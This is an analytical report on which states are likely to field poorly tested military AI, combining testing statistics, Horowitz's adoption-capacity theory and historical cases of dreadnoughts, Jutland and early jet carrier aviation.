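# Which States Are Likely to Field Less Reliable Military AI First, and Why

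## What counts as military AI, and what makes it reliable

Military AI is software that performs recognition, prediction, planning or control for armed forces, whether inside a weapon or advising a commander. Automation in weapons is much older. Naval mines and heat-seeking missiles strike without further human decision, and Israel deployed the Harpy, a drone that homes in on radar signals, in the late 1980s. These weapons follow simple rules and behave predictably. Newer systems rely on machine learning, in which a program adjusts its internal settings until its outputs match a large collection of examples. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) argues that this change calls for separate rules, because learned software can fail in ways older weapons did not.

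### From drones to staff offices

Terminal guidance is software that steers a drone or missile to its target in the last part of the flight, often after the operator's radio link is lost. Much of the demand for it comes from jamming, which can cut that link. One current example is the Bumblebee, a drone from Swift Beat, the company of former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt. According to LB.ua's *Спинити розвиток вже неможливо* (2026), the Ukrainian brigade Khartiia said in March that the drone's software picks out a particular target, locks on and steers to impact, with or without a pilot and under jamming. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of New York Times reporting, explains that an operator usually chooses the target and machine vision only locks on and follows. Russia and Ukraine are both testing drones whose software also makes the final choice of target.

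Decision-support systems propose or rank targets or plans for humans to approve. Many build on target recognition, which means finding vehicles, launchers or people in imagery and other sensor data. The largest American example is Palantir's Maven Smart System, which combines intelligence from many sources and speeds up targeting. According to a Pentagon official, it had about 50,000 users in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). Another official credited it with helping US forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days, or about 340 a day, during Epic Fury, the 2026 campaign against Iran. That rate doesn't show how many of the targets were correctly identified.

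General-purpose language models, the technology behind civilian chatbots, help staffs with office work and other tasks. The Pentagon opened a portal named GenAI.mil in December 2025, and it now offers Google's Gemini, OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok. *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'* (Harper, 2026) reports 1.7 million users among some 3 million personnel, about half a million of them heavy users. *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) gives a higher count, from another conversation with officials. The department also plans to put such models on its secret and top-secret networks.

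Office software and targeting software are already hard to separate. The US military reportedly used Claude, Anthropic's general-purpose model, in opening its operations against Iran (Sullivan 2026, *Military AI as 'Abnormal' Technology*). This is a good reason to count staff tools as military AI, although the criteria that Simmons-Edler and colleagues propose cover only systems that contribute to decisions about lethal force. These systems differ in how easily people can notice their errors. When a drone misses, the crater shows it, but a bad target recommendation looks like a good one until somebody checks the ground, and an error in a staff summary may never be noticed.

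### Unreliable, untested and unlawful

Engineers have a settled definition of reliability. *RELIABILITY*, a NASA explainer by Adams, defines it as the probability that an item performs its intended function without failure, for a given time and under given conditions, and adds that a reliability statement needs all four parts to be complete. SEBoK's *Reliability (glossary)*, a reference work for systems engineers, uses nearly the same wording and notes that it is close to that of the US Defense Acquisition Guidebook. For military AI, this report refines the definition to mean the probability that a system does what it is meant to do, *without harmful error*, in the conditions in which it is used. A targeting model can fail by overlooking a tank or by labelling a school bus as one, and a single success rate does not distinguish between these errors. Operators can usually trade one error for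 the other by changing how confident the software must be before it reports a target.

A strike on the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia on July 6, 2026 shows why each part of the definition matters. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) cites Ukrainian officials and specialists, who say that operators sent a Molniya drone towards a gas station and that onboard software, trained to recognise propane tanks, selected the target during the last stretch. By their account, the drone failed to get round a building, exploded nearby and killed three people. The system failed at its intended function in a built-up street. The strike can't be used to calculate a failure rate, because nobody outside Russia knows how many similar flights succeeded.

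A commander who knows a system's failure rate can plan around it, even if the rate is high. If a drone fails three times in ten and each failure is independent of the others, three drones sent at one target will all fail only 2.7% of the time, so the planner can send three and keep them away from crowded streets. When a system is untested, meaning that its failure rate in the conditions of use is unknown, the planner cannot tell whether to send two drones or twenty. It is also doubtful that failures are independent, since every drone in a batch carries the same software and a scene that makes one fail will probably make them all fail. An untested system may turn out to be excellent, but its users have no grounds for deciding where to trust it.

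Lawful use is also separate from reliability. If the Molniya's software had worked as intended, the drone would have hit propane tanks at a civilian gas station, but better guidance would not have determined whether they were a lawful target. The US Department of War's summary of its policy on autonomous weapons lists reliability under realistic conditions and use in accordance with the law of war as separate requirements.

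Sullivan, a law professor at the US Military Academy, reports that Lavender and Habsora, Israel's targeting tools in Gaza, raised the number of targets the army identified from 50 a year to 100 a day. He adds that their accuracy is unknown and hotly debated. Even if every target was lawful, a much longer list could sharply raise civilian deaths without any breach of the rule that commanders weigh expected civilian harm against military advantage, because they do so strike by strike, with no running total. A perfectly reliable system could therefore still do great harm. Reliability still affects lawfulness, though, because a commander who uses a weapon that cannot tell soldiers from civilians may break the law for that reason alone.

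### Why learned systems fail in new conditions

A recognition model learns from labelled pictures of, say, tanks and trucks. Training teaches it to use any pattern that separates the two in those pictures, even one a person would think irrelevant. If most of the tanks stand under trees, the model may rely partly on foliage to identify them. More pictures from the same forest will not expose this shortcut, because it still gives the right answer there. In a desert without foliage, accuracy drops, but the model keeps producing labels in the same format.

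Simmons-Edler and colleagues use this same example, a model trained in forests that misidentifies desert vehicles, to illustrate brittleness. A brittle model rapidly loses performance outside its training data, sometimes after changes that a human would expect to make no difference. They add that a system trained on many climates, including the tropics, can fail in the same way if developers check and tune it only in temperate Europe. Each round of tuning fits the system more closely to Europe, so it underperforms in the tropics. Because this is a position paper and the forest and desert case is an example scenario, it is better evidence for the mechanism than for the size of the drop.

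Human analysts also make mistakes. Sullivan cites military researchers who traced about half of the civilian harm incidents between 2007 and 2012 to misidentification. Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, reject the idea that an AI system is good enough if it beats the average analyst. They argue that its failures differ distinctly and unpredictably from those of people, and that defence systems should meet explicit risk thresholds like those engineers worked out for nuclear power. Nobody has yet agreed on such thresholds for AI. Their objection is convincing where armies have built their safeguards around human mistakes, but weaker where a commander must choose between a tired analyst and a model. Even then, the comparison requires error rates for both under the same conditions, and an untested system has no such rate.

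Updates also make old test results out of date, because each result applies to one version of the software. Retraining a model on desert footage changes the same internal settings it uses in forests, so its performance in forests may rise or fall. *Just preparation for war and AI-enabled weapons* (2023), an article on the ethics of preparing for war, argues that testers must repeat some of their work whenever a weapon enters a new environment, and must decide when accumulated changes have in effect produced a new weapon. The problem is more obvious with portals such as GenAI.mil, where testers can learn little about Grok from a trial of Gemini. Results can also go out of date when the software stays the same, because seasons change and an enemy who learns what a drone looks for will put out decoys.

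### How many trials are enough

Testers can calculate an upper bound on a system's failure rate from a run of trials without failures. Suppose the system fails with probability *p* on each trial and the trials are independent. The chance of *n* trials without a failure is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance is 5%. Setting (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 and taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so the bound is roughly 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

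Thirty trials without a failure rule out only failure rates above about 10%, and 300 rule out rates above about 1%. Ruling out rates above one in a thousand takes 3,000. After thirty clean trials the true rate may be well below 10%, but the evidence cannot exclude a rate close to that. A drone that fails on average once in twenty flights has about a one in five chance of completing thirty trials without a failure. One failure in 300 trials raises the upper bound on the failure rate to about 1.6%, and the testers then need roughly 475 trials in total, with no second failure, to bring it back to 1%.

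Over 13,000 strikes, the total for Epic Fury, an error rate of 1% would mean 130 wrong strikes and a rate of 10% would mean 1,300. These figures are not estimates of Maven's accuracy, but they show how little thirty good demonstrations can establish about a system that thousands of people use every day.

A measured failure rate holds only for the conditions it was measured in, so testers need more trials for each new set of battlefield conditions. Four kinds of terrain, three of light and weather, jamming on or off, and three types of target already make 72 combinations. *Just preparation for war and AI-enabled weapons* calls the full range of scenarios to test "immense, if not infinite". To show a failure rate below 1% in each of the 72 combinations, testers would need 300 trials without a failure in each, or 21,600 in total. If they spread only 300 trials evenly across all 72, each combination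 would get about four, and four trials without a failure exclude only failure rates above 53%. Testers can reduce the number of trials by concentrating on the hardest cases, using simulation, or assuming that similar conditions produce similar results. But brittleness undermines that last assumption in particular, and the same article warns against relying on simulated data where the stakes are high.

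The assumption that test trials are independent also fails easily. Three hundred flights over one field on one sunny afternoon are closer to one repeated trial than to 300 independent ones. In war, the adversary picks the conditions and has every reason to pick those in which the software is weakest.

Combat produces thousands of trials, but they are evidence of reliability only if someone finds out what each strike hit. Sullivan explains why this often does not happen: knowledge of the ground is incomplete, analysts tend to see what they expect, institutions reward reports of success, and secrecy keeps outside reviewers away from the data. Testing before use avoids part of this problem but requires ranges, targets and skilled people. The US Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2023) requires realistic testing of autonomous weapons, and its *DOD Manual 5000.101* (2024) sets test procedures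 for AI-enabled systems.

### What "first" and "weaker" mean

Fielding a system means giving it to units for real operations, as opposed to developing or demonstrating it. The first state to field a poorly tested system is the first to use it in operations, regardless of who invented it or showed it at an arms fair. A system can be fielded even if officials say it is being tested. Ukraine says that Russia has been "testing" autonomous drones in Zaporizhzhia since May 2026, but a test with a live warhead over an enemy city is operational use.

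The survey of military AI by Simmons-Edler and colleagues, which covers public information from 2019 to 2024, shows how much inventing military AI can differ from fielding it. Every Russian and Iranian system on their list had been deployed, while all three Chinese entries were still demonstrations. The list cannot be used to rank countries, because it is a set of examples and includes some uncrewed vehicles in which AI may play a small part. Public information also reveals more about the faults of systems used in combat. Ukrainian investigators could study the Molniya because its wreckage fell on their territory, but only its owner can study a system that has never seen combat. A lack of published test results shows only that outsiders do not know the failure rate, which the army using the system may know well.

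People often confuse two senses of *weaker*. A state can be weak in absolute terms, with little money, few engineers and no proper test ranges, or it can be a laggard, behind a particular rival in a particular technology. A wealthy country with excellent laboratories is a laggard if its main opponent is two years ahead in drone software, and a poor country is not one if its only likely enemy has no such software. If poverty drives early and careless fielding, the first cases of unreliable military AI should come from states that cannot afford to test. If lagging behind a rival drives it, they may come from states that could afford to test but decide they have no time.

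## Why some states adopt new weapons and others do not

In 1979 Kenneth Waltz, the founder of neorealism in international relations, compared states to firms in a market. A firm that ignores a competitor's better methods loses customers, and a state that ignores a rival's better weapons may lose its independence, because no higher authority protects it. Waltz therefore expected states to copy the most successful power quickly. *Best Practices and Elite Belief* (Haym and Motin, 2025) describes the cycle neorealists expect, in which state B imitates whatever makes state A stronger, then devises something better, which A copies in turn. On this view, rivals that face a shared threat should adopt similar weapons at about the same time, whatever their wealth.

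Wealth and administrative capacity do not explain the outcome in Haym and Motin's comparison of Qing China and Japan after Western powers forced their way into East Asia in the mid-nineteenth century. China was large and wealthy and had a centuries-old bureaucracy, while Japan's central authorities had limited control over their own territory until 1868. Yet Japan reformed within a few decades and defeated Russia in 1905, while China declined until its central government collapsed. Haym and Motin attribute the difference to each state's past standing in its region. The rulers and officials of a long-dominant state trust the methods that seem to have kept it dominant, while those of a long-weak state know that theirs are failing. This seems to support the claim that weaker states adopt new weapons first, but Haym and Motin limit their argument to great powers and states large enough to become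 one, because reform may not save a small state. Two countries are also weak evidence for a general rule.

### Money and organization

In *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), the political scientist Michael Horowitz argues that states adopt major military innovations unevenly because their capacity to do so differs. His adoption-capacity theory defines these innovations as large changes in how leading armed forces fight, which usually require more than a new device. Each has a demonstration point, when its first user reveals its full potential, as the United States did with the atomic bomb at Hiroshima. Other states then decide how to respond, and their chances of adopting the innovation depend on how much money and organizational change it requires.

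Financial intensity is the money and other resources that adoption requires. It rises with the cost per unit and falls if civilian industry already pays for part of the technology. Horowitz (2018) points out in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* that railways spread quickly as a military tool because merchants wanted them anyway, whereas stealth has only military uses and few states can copy it. Organizational capital is an armed force's ability to change its doctrine, education and training to use new technology. Equipment alone does not provide it. In the mid-nineteenth century every European country had access to railways, rifles and the telegraph, but the Prussian army was the first to combine them to project power rapidly.

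A state can adopt an innovation successfully only if it has the money and organizational capital the innovation requires. If it has too little of either, it may try and fail. The more money or organizational capital an innovation requires, the fewer states can adopt it successfully, so it spreads more slowly. Horowitz acknowledges that a state's goals, threats, information and domestic politics also affect whether it tries.

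Organizational capital is hard to observe, and inferring it from successful adoption is circular. Horowitz therefore looks for signs of it that predate the innovation. He reads internal documents to find a force's critical task, which is what its members think it exists to do. A force that defines its task by a method finds it hard to give that method up. Horowitz's *Nonstate Actors and the Diffusion of Innovations* (2010) recounts how the US Army's emphasis on overwhelming firepower made it harder to adopt counterinsurgency methods in Vietnam. He also checks budgets for how much a force spends on experiments.

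Horowitz's remaining measure is organizational age, the number of years since a state's armed forces went through a change of regime or defeat in a major war. The idea comes from the economist Mancur Olson, who argued that long-settled societies accumulate interest groups with a stake in present arrangements. By this measure, an army that rebuilt itself after a defeat ten years ago is younger, and readier to change, than one that has gone a century without losing. Horowitz estimates the organizational capital an innovation requires from the level its first adopter had. This may overstate the requirement, since the first adopter has to work out things that later adopters can copy.

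### What each combination predicts

Costly innovations tend to preserve the existing ranking of powers because only rich states can afford to adopt them, while cheap ones tend to threaten it. Innovations that require deep organizational change give the first adopter a longer lead, and they can be hard to adopt even for wealthy states if their bureaucracies resist change.

| Money needed | Organizational change needed | What Horowitz's theory implies | His case |
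|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | Slow, narrow spread and a long lead for the first adopter | Aircraft carriers |
| High | Low | Spread among states that can pay, and wider as costs fall | Nuclear weapons |
| Low | High | Young, flexible organizations adopt, and established ones hesitate | Suicide bombing |
| Low | Low | Fast, wide spread and a short lead for the first adopter | None |

According to the Yale Review of International Studies' *Book Review*, Horowitz rates battleships as medium on both counts. None of his main cases is low on both, though some cheap military software may be.

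Nuclear weapons require comparatively little reorganization, because even a crude bomb confers enormous power. A state can also invest in a programme gradually. According to a review in *Strategic Studies Quarterly* of Horowitz's *The Diffusion of Military Power*, the cost of entry has fallen as information has spread and more scientists have gained nuclear experience, which has allowed new states to adopt the weapons.

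Most terrorist groups never used suicide bombing, although they could afford it. Horowitz cites an estimate of $150 for the bomb itself. The Provisional IRA and the Basque group ETA, which had settled methods by the early 1980s, did not adopt the tactic. Al-Qaeda had few established methods to unlearn. It already had money, weapons and committed members, but it needed know-how that only experienced practitioners could pass on, so it sent commanders and operatives to study with Hezbollah before its 1998 attacks on American embassies in East Africa.

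### Countering, allying and staying out

A state that cannot or will not adopt an innovation can try to counter it, ally with or against the adopter, or stay neutral. Most countries have used submarines and anti-ship missiles to counter aircraft carriers instead of building carriers of their own. Many states able to build nuclear weapons have instead relied on the United States and accepted alliance obligations in return. An ally gives up some freedom of action, but its partner may pass on technology and knowledge that make later adoption quicker.

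Neutrality is mainly an option for states at peace. Horowitz observes that terrorist groups, which are always fighting, cannot hide or become neutral, and a state under attack is in much the same position. It may not have time to negotiate an alliance or develop a countermeasure, so war should push it to adopt new weapons even if its capacity to do so is poor.

Critics say that Horowitz gives threats too little weight. The Yale Review of International Studies cites North Korea, which acquired nuclear weapons despite having one of the world's poorest economies. Horowitz argues that threats may explain which states try to adopt a weapon but not which succeed, and that analysts often infer the level of threat from the adoption itself. His defence is sound but incomplete, because North Korea also shows that a government can change its own capacity. States typically spend between 1% and 10% of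 national income on their armed forces, so two economies of the same size could differ tenfold in the money available for a new weapon. A poor state that feels threatened may therefore spend more on a particular weapon than a richer state that feels secure.

### The dispute over suicide bombing

Horowitz tested the theory statistically on 233 terrorist groups, 41 of which adopted suicide bombing. Andrea and Mauro Gilli reworked the analysis in *The spread of military innovations* (2014). After correcting problems in its design, they concluded that the case does not support the theory. Horowitz replied in January 2015 on H-Diplo/ISSF, an online forum for scholars of diplomacy and security, and the Gillis answered him there.

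Much of the exchange concerned organizational age, which Horowitz had calculated by subtracting a group's founding year from 2006. Gilli and Gilli point out in their *Authors' Response to Michael C. Horowitz* (2015) that, of two groups that each lasted one year, one formed in 1983 gets an age of 23 and one formed in 2005 gets an age of 1. The measure therefore doesn't show how long a group had to grow rigid. Groups that formed later had also seen more suicide attacks to copy, and 18 of the 41 adopters formed after September 11, 2001. Horowitz replied that what mattered was whether a group had formed before or after the tactic's debut in the early 1980s, but this doesn't separate the effect of flexibility from that of exposure to earlier attacks.

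The Gillis preferred to measure size because research on business innovation shows that large firms struggle with disruptive change. Horowitz objected that size was irrelevant to his theory and that their categories were too coarse, since one covered groups of 100 to 1,000 members. The Gillis accepted that the cut-off points could affect the results. In both sides' tests, though, size either made no difference or made adoption more likely, which does not support the idea that large groups are too rigid to change.

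The more important disagreement for forecasting concerned motive. Horowitz had assumed that all the groups had a motive to consider suicide attacks, so his analysis treated every group that did not adopt them as unable to. The Gillis added a measure of motive, the number of armoured vehicles per hundred soldiers in the enemy's army, reasoning that groups facing harder targets have more use for suicide attacks. With this measure included, the effect of organizational age was no longer statistically significant at the 5% level in seven of their nine models. Horowitz answered that bombers mostly attack stationary targets such as police stations, so the number of armoured vehicles is a poor measure of how hard their targets are to attack, and that the vehicle data ended in 2001. The Gillis replied that about 77% of attacks hit security or political targets, which armies and police generally protect.

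The Gillis' measure of motive is rough, but their objection stands. A state without a new weapon may be unable to adopt it or may simply have no use for it, and forecasters who ignore the difference will mistake peaceful states for incapable ones. The objection does not refute the broader theory. The Gillis accept that organizational factors matter, and they found that such factors constrained the spread of drones.

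### Weapons that are hard to copy

In *The Diffusion of Drone Warfare?* (2016), the Gillis dispute the assumption that money and flexibility are enough to adopt an advanced weapon. They argue that producing one requires laboratories, testing and production facilities, and experience that a country cannot easily borrow from other industries, and that using it takes organizational support and infrastructure. They examined surveillance drones, uncrewed combat aircraft, and loitering munitions, which circle an area before diving onto a target. Even the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and France struggled to produce or adopt such systems, and the Gillis concluded that fears about the spread of drone warfare were greatly exaggerated.

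*Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (2018), by Andrea and Mauro Gilli, argues that weapons have grown so complex that imitators can no longer easily match the performance of the best ones, even with espionage and global trade. Scholars had often assumed that a rising state could save time and money by copying the leader's research. Much of the necessary knowledge is tacit, meaning that engineers acquire it through practice and cannot fully write it down. In *War on the Rocks*, the Gillis quote former US defence secretary Ashton Carter and his co-authors on this point: "what cannot be written down can hardly be stolen." The 2018 paper contrasts Imperial Germany, which matched Britain's big-gun battleships, with China, which has had difficulty imitating American stealth fighters.

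Weapons are hard to copy partly because they must be reliable, and an imitator can build a jet engine that runs but is still far from one that pilots can trust. The Diplomat's *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology* (2019), also by the Gillis, gives the example of an engine with a 0.1% probability of failure, which is too high for a single-engine fighter. If that probability applied to each flight, a fleet making 20,000 flights a year would lose about twenty aircraft.

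Horowitz had already called stealth uniquely difficult to copy among the military technologies of the past few hundred years. If he is right, stealth fighters are a poor guide to weapons that use commercial parts. He and Shahryar Pasandideh responded to the Gillis in *Correspondence* (2019), an exchange in the journal *International Security*. Ukrainian and Russian units now use attack drones that can steer themselves to a target, which weakens the Gillis' forecast for the cheaper end of the drone market. The Gillis' point about performance may still hold, since a state can copy a drone's airframe and load recognition software onto it without matching the accuracy of the original.

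A state also risks less by fielding a poorly tested small drone than a poorly tested fighter. When a fighter's engine fails, the air force may lose a trained pilot, so it has a strong reason to delay the aircraft until the engine improves. The operator of a small drone loses only a cheap machine if its software fails, though the failure may harm people near the target. A lack of testing facilities could therefore keep a state from fielding a fighter but do little to stop it fielding a drone.

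### Reliability as a cost of adoption

Adoption-capacity theory addresses which states adopt a new weapon and how soon, but covers little about how often the adopted system fails. Horowitz expects adopters to use a weapon competently, and the Yale Review of International Studies criticizes his standard for carriers as so high that France does not meet it. But the same review objects that he treats adoption as yes or no. An army whose drones hit the right target nine times in ten and one whose drones hit it three times in ten would both count as adopters.

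In his 2018 article on AI, Horowitz assumes that operators will use AI systems only if those systems are at least as effective or reliable as crewed or remotely piloted ones. An untested system has no known failure rate to compare. In war, jamming can also change the comparison by cutting the radio link to remotely piloted drones. A commander without that alternative may reasonably choose software that often misses.

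This suggests extending the theory to include the demands of establishing reliability, which can exceed those of acquiring the weapon. Let *t* be the capacity needed to find out how often a system fails in the conditions of use and to act on the result, and let *T* be the capacity a state has. A state that lacks enough money or organization will usually fail to field the weapon. A state that lacks only enough testing capacity can still issue it to troops on schedule, without knowing its failure rate. The states most likely to field untested systems are therefore those with *F* ≥ *f* and *O* ≥ *o* but *T* < *t*. If a weapon becomes cheaper and easier to use while trials stay as demanding, more states will fall into this group.

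Testing a weapon can cost more than buying it. Suppose each of the 21,600 trials in the earlier example, which covered 72 combinations of battlefield conditions, uses up one drone. A state that wants to field 5,000 drones would then spend more than four times as much on test drones as on the ones it fields, before paying for ranges and analysts. A state buying a million would add only about 2% to its bill. Real programmes can recover some drones and use simulation, so the ratio may be much lower. But a smaller order does not need fewer trials, so small buyers are at a disadvantage even when each drone is cheap.

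Testing may conflict with the rest of organizational capital. Horowitz says that armed forces will need people trained in quality and reliability assurance for AI, which could make testing part of that capital. But he also argues that organizations with many decision levels and veto points are slow to change, and an independent test office with the power to delay a weapon is a veto point. Having few such offices may lead a young force both to adopt weapons quickly and to overlook their faults.

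The idea that states with less capacity to test will field less reliable systems does not explain why a state with ample capacity might choose not to use it, for example because a rival is ahead. The idea would also be wrong if systems fielded by states with little capacity to test failed no more often than those of other states. Battleships, aircraft carriers and precision munitions offer a first check, because records show which states acquired them and, at least roughly, how well they worked.

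## Dreadnoughts and aircraft carriers: buying a ship and learning to use it

HMS Dreadnought joined Britain's Royal Navy in December 1906 and made older battleships obsolete. Those ships carried a few heavy guns and many medium ones, while Dreadnought's main battery had only heavy guns, which in theory made it easier to correct their aim. It was also the first large warship with steam turbines. Other navies ordered ships of the same type, which all became known as dreadnoughts. In 1918 Britain produced another new kind of ship, the aircraft carrier. If poor or late adopters are bound to be less reliable, their ships should have had breakdowns and fatal accidents more often than the leaders' ships did at the same stage.

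Few states could pay for a dreadnought, and fewer could build one. *The 'Loose Dreadnoughts'* (Erhart, 2019), a thesis on the naval race in South America, notes that by 1916 only six dreadnoughts belonged to states other than the major powers. Four of the six were in South America. By then Britain had taken over ships its yards were building for Chile and the Ottoman Empire.

### Brazil, Argentina and Chile

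Brazil could not build a battleship, but coffee and rubber had made it rich enough to order three dreadnoughts from British yards in 1907. Only Britain and the United States had started building dreadnoughts earlier. Germany overtook Brazil when a strike delayed the first Brazilian ship, Minas Geraes, which was one of the most powerful battleships in the world. Brazil still received it in January 1910, ahead of several great powers and more than three years before France had a dreadnought in service. Its sister ship, São Paulo, followed in July.

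Prestige was a major motive. *Naval arms race between Argentina, Chile and Brazil (1891-1923)*, a study in Spanish, attributes the competition to a regional belief that stronger navies would bring success in international politics. Argentina feared a Brazilian blockade of the River Plate and ordered two larger ships from American yards. Chile, Argentina's rival, then ordered two from Britain.

Ammunition, better docks and upkeep cost Brazil roughly another 80% of its ships' purchase price within five years. The naval historian Robert Scheina put the price at £6.1 million, with another £0.6 million for ammunition and £0.8 million for docks. Upkeep and related costs in the first five years came to about £3.7 million. Argentina's two ships cost nearly a fifth of its government's yearly income, before any running costs.

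Brazil also lacked crews. A dreadnought needed close to a thousand men, and *The black admiral and his silver battleship* (Pesquisa FAPESP, 2009), an article on research by the political scientist João Roberto Martins Filho, reports that the two ships suddenly took up a third of the navy's men. The navy forced some men into service from the streets and jails, and white officers still flogged the mostly black sailors, although the law had banned flogging in 1889. Martins Filho argues that the ships upset this arrangement because they required the skills and discipline of a modern factory, and because the sailors who went to Britain to fetch them saw a navy that worked without flogging.

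On the night of 22 November 1910, after a flogging of at least 200 lashes, sailors seized Minas Geraes. Sailors also took over São Paulo, along with a new cruiser and an older warship. The government still had eight new destroyers, but they lacked the parts needed to fire torpedoes until two days after the revolt began. Congress granted an amnesty, but the navy soon broke it. The navy discharged at least 1,800 seamen, removed the breechblocks from the dreadnoughts' guns and left the ships at anchor for long periods.

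In his report for 1912, the British minister to Brazil, W.H.D. Haggard, passed on an estimate from Armstrong, the shipbuilder, that returning the ships to active service would cost £700,000, more than a tenth of their price after less than three years. He added that only the mechanics Armstrong had supplied under its guarantee understood the machinery. Both claims call for caution, because Armstrong stood to earn money from repairs and Haggard believed that men of mixed race could never operate a modern warship.

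The mutineers had already shown that Haggard's belief was wrong. Without their officers, they took four warships out through a difficult channel, practised battle manoeuvres and returned without an accident. The American military attaché called their handling of the ships "nothing short of wonderful", and observers credited the crews' training in Britain. Brazil had sailors who could work the ships, but its navy expelled many of them. For the forecast, whether a state has skilled people is a separate question from whether its institutions will keep them.

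The neglect showed when Brazil joined the First World War. In June 1918 São Paulo left for a refit in New York, and 14 of its 18 boilers failed the next day. Ninety sailors from a visiting American battleship made the emergency repairs, and the journey took 42 days. Erhart also records better periods, such as 1913, when Minas Geraes sailed to the United States without reported trouble, and 1922, when São Paulo's gunners, after the refit, hit 85% of their targets at 2,000 metres. That exercise is weak evidence of how the crew would have shot in a battle. At Jutland, the largest battle between dreadnoughts, the fleets fired at about 16,000 yards, seven times as far. By 1924 São Paulo's condensers were failing again.

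Ships from two different yards had trouble, which poor upkeep explains more easily than bad workmanship at both. Vickers built São Paulo, while Armstrong built two Brazilian cruisers whose condensers and boilers had deteriorated so far by 1917 that they could reach only two-thirds of their original speed. *Tropic of Capricorn*, an article by the wargame publisher Avalanche Press, asks whether the builders rather than the crews were to blame for the breakdowns, which is possible for any one ship.

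Turbine trouble delayed the trials of both Argentine ships in the United States, and one of them, Moreno, sank a barge and ran aground twice on departure. The Argentine navy later sent both back to American yards for new boilers and turbines, and they served until the 1950s. Argentina could keep the ships running, but neither ever fought, so their record doesn't show how they would have performed in combat.

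Chile did better, although an earthquake in 1906 and a slump in nitrate exports had delayed its plans. Britain bought Chile's first ship, Almirante Latorre, during construction, used it through the First World War and sold it back in 1920 for less than half its construction cost. In 1941 Latorre was still in good enough condition for the United States to offer to buy it. Chile's navy had learned from Britain's for decades, with officers gaining experience aboard British ships since the 1830s and a British naval mission arriving in 1911. Latorre is not directly comparable with Brazil's ships, because it was a newer design and British crews had already run it for five years. Its crew also mutinied over pay cuts in 1931, despite the ship's good upkeep. Still, the three cases give little support to a simple link between poverty and unreliability. All three states bought ships abroad with money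 they could barely spare, and the ships' condition depended heavily on what each navy did afterwards.

### Design faults and unsafe habits

Austria-Hungary took the opposite course and built its own dreadnoughts. The four it completed between 1912 and 1915 carried their heavy guns in triple turrets, which few navies had tried. The design left too little space between the outer hull and the inner wall meant to contain a torpedo's explosion. For political reasons, the government gave one ship, Szent István, to a Hungarian yard that had never built a battleship. In June 1918 an Italian motor boat hit the ship with two torpedoes, and it sank within three hours.

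Experienced builders also made fragile ships. Britain's Audacious, a newer and larger type of dreadnought, sank after hitting a single mine in 1914. All navies were still learning how to protect ships below the waterline, because peacetime trials tested speed and gunnery but not the effect of a torpedo strike. Szent István's builders probably made a known weakness worse, but one ship is too little evidence to tell by how much.

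The Royal Navy's losses at Jutland on 31 May 1916 are harder to explain by inexperience. Defence-in-Depth's *The Battle of Jutland* (2016) gives British casualties as 6,768 killed and wounded, against 3,058 German. Three British battlecruisers, fast ships with heavy guns and thinner armour than battleships, blew up. According to an early account from the U.S. Naval Institute (1919), several shells hit Indefatigable near its rear turret at 4.06 p.m., minutes after firing began. A magazine, the store of propellant deep in the hull, exploded and the ship sank.

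A turret's crew brings propellant up from the magazine in stages, and anti-flash doors along the way keep a turret fire from reaching the propellant below. British crews had weakened this protection to fire faster. Naval Gazing (2018), a naval-history blog, reports that they packed extra charges of cordite, the British propellant, into the handling rooms between turret and magazine, opened the sealed cases early, stored some charges unprotected, and removed most of the anti-flash doors. In late 1915 Admiral Jellicoe, who commanded the British fleet, had warned that the push for speed was "being carried to excess", according to *Gunnery Performance*, a page on the Jutland 1916 website. Two of the three battlecruisers that blew up at Jutland, Invincible and Queen Mary, had the fastest gunners in their force.

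Gunnery practice rewarded this behaviour. A crew that fired faster got a better result at once, while the extra danger stayed hidden until an enemy shell penetrated a turret. Years of practice had made the crews better at what the navy measured but their ships less safe. Germany had an earlier warning in January 1915, when a fire swept through turrets of the battlecruiser Seydlitz at the Dogger Bank. Jutland 1916's *Battleship Design and Anti Flash* explains that the German navy then limited the propellant in its turrets and redesigned the doors.

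Historians still dispute how much these habits contributed to the loss. Defence-in-Depth points to the propellant, since fires in British cordite were more likely to grow into magazine explosions than fires in German propellant. The battlecruiser Lion, which sailed with the same force and used the same propellant, offers a partial test. Its chief gunner, Alexander Grant, had restricted the open stacking of cordite despite strong opposition, and the ship survived a shell that wrecked one of its turrets. But a dying officer had also ordered the crew to flood the magazine, so Grant's rules may not fully explain its survival. Most plausibly, the best-practised navy in the world chose careless handling, and its volatile propellant made that choice far more dangerous.

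### Forty years of carrier accidents

The Royal Navy valued its first carriers mainly for aircraft that could observe where its battleships' shells fell. It was the best battleship navy in the world and used the new ship to support what it already did well. The American and Japanese navies turned the carrier into a mobile airfield. Horowitz, in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*, warns that the United States could repeat Britain's mistake with AI and lose its lead to a rival that uses the technology better.

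By 1945 the United States Navy led the world in carrier aviation, but jets then made much of its experience out of date. Jets approached the deck faster than propeller aircraft and burned fuel so quickly that a pilot who missed a landing had little time to try again. In the history *The U.S. Navy's Transition to Jets*, Rubel (2010), a former naval aviator, proposes treating the transition as complete when the navy's accident rate fell to that of the US Air Force. The first operational navy jet appeared in 1947, and the rates did not converge until 1988.

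Between 1949 and 1988 the Navy and Marine Corps lost almost 12,000 aircraft of all types and more than 8,500 aircrew, mostly in accidents rather than combat. That is about 300 aircraft a year. In 1954 alone they lost 776 aircraft and 535 crew, and had well over 50 accidents per 100,000 flight hours. The rate today is normally one or less.

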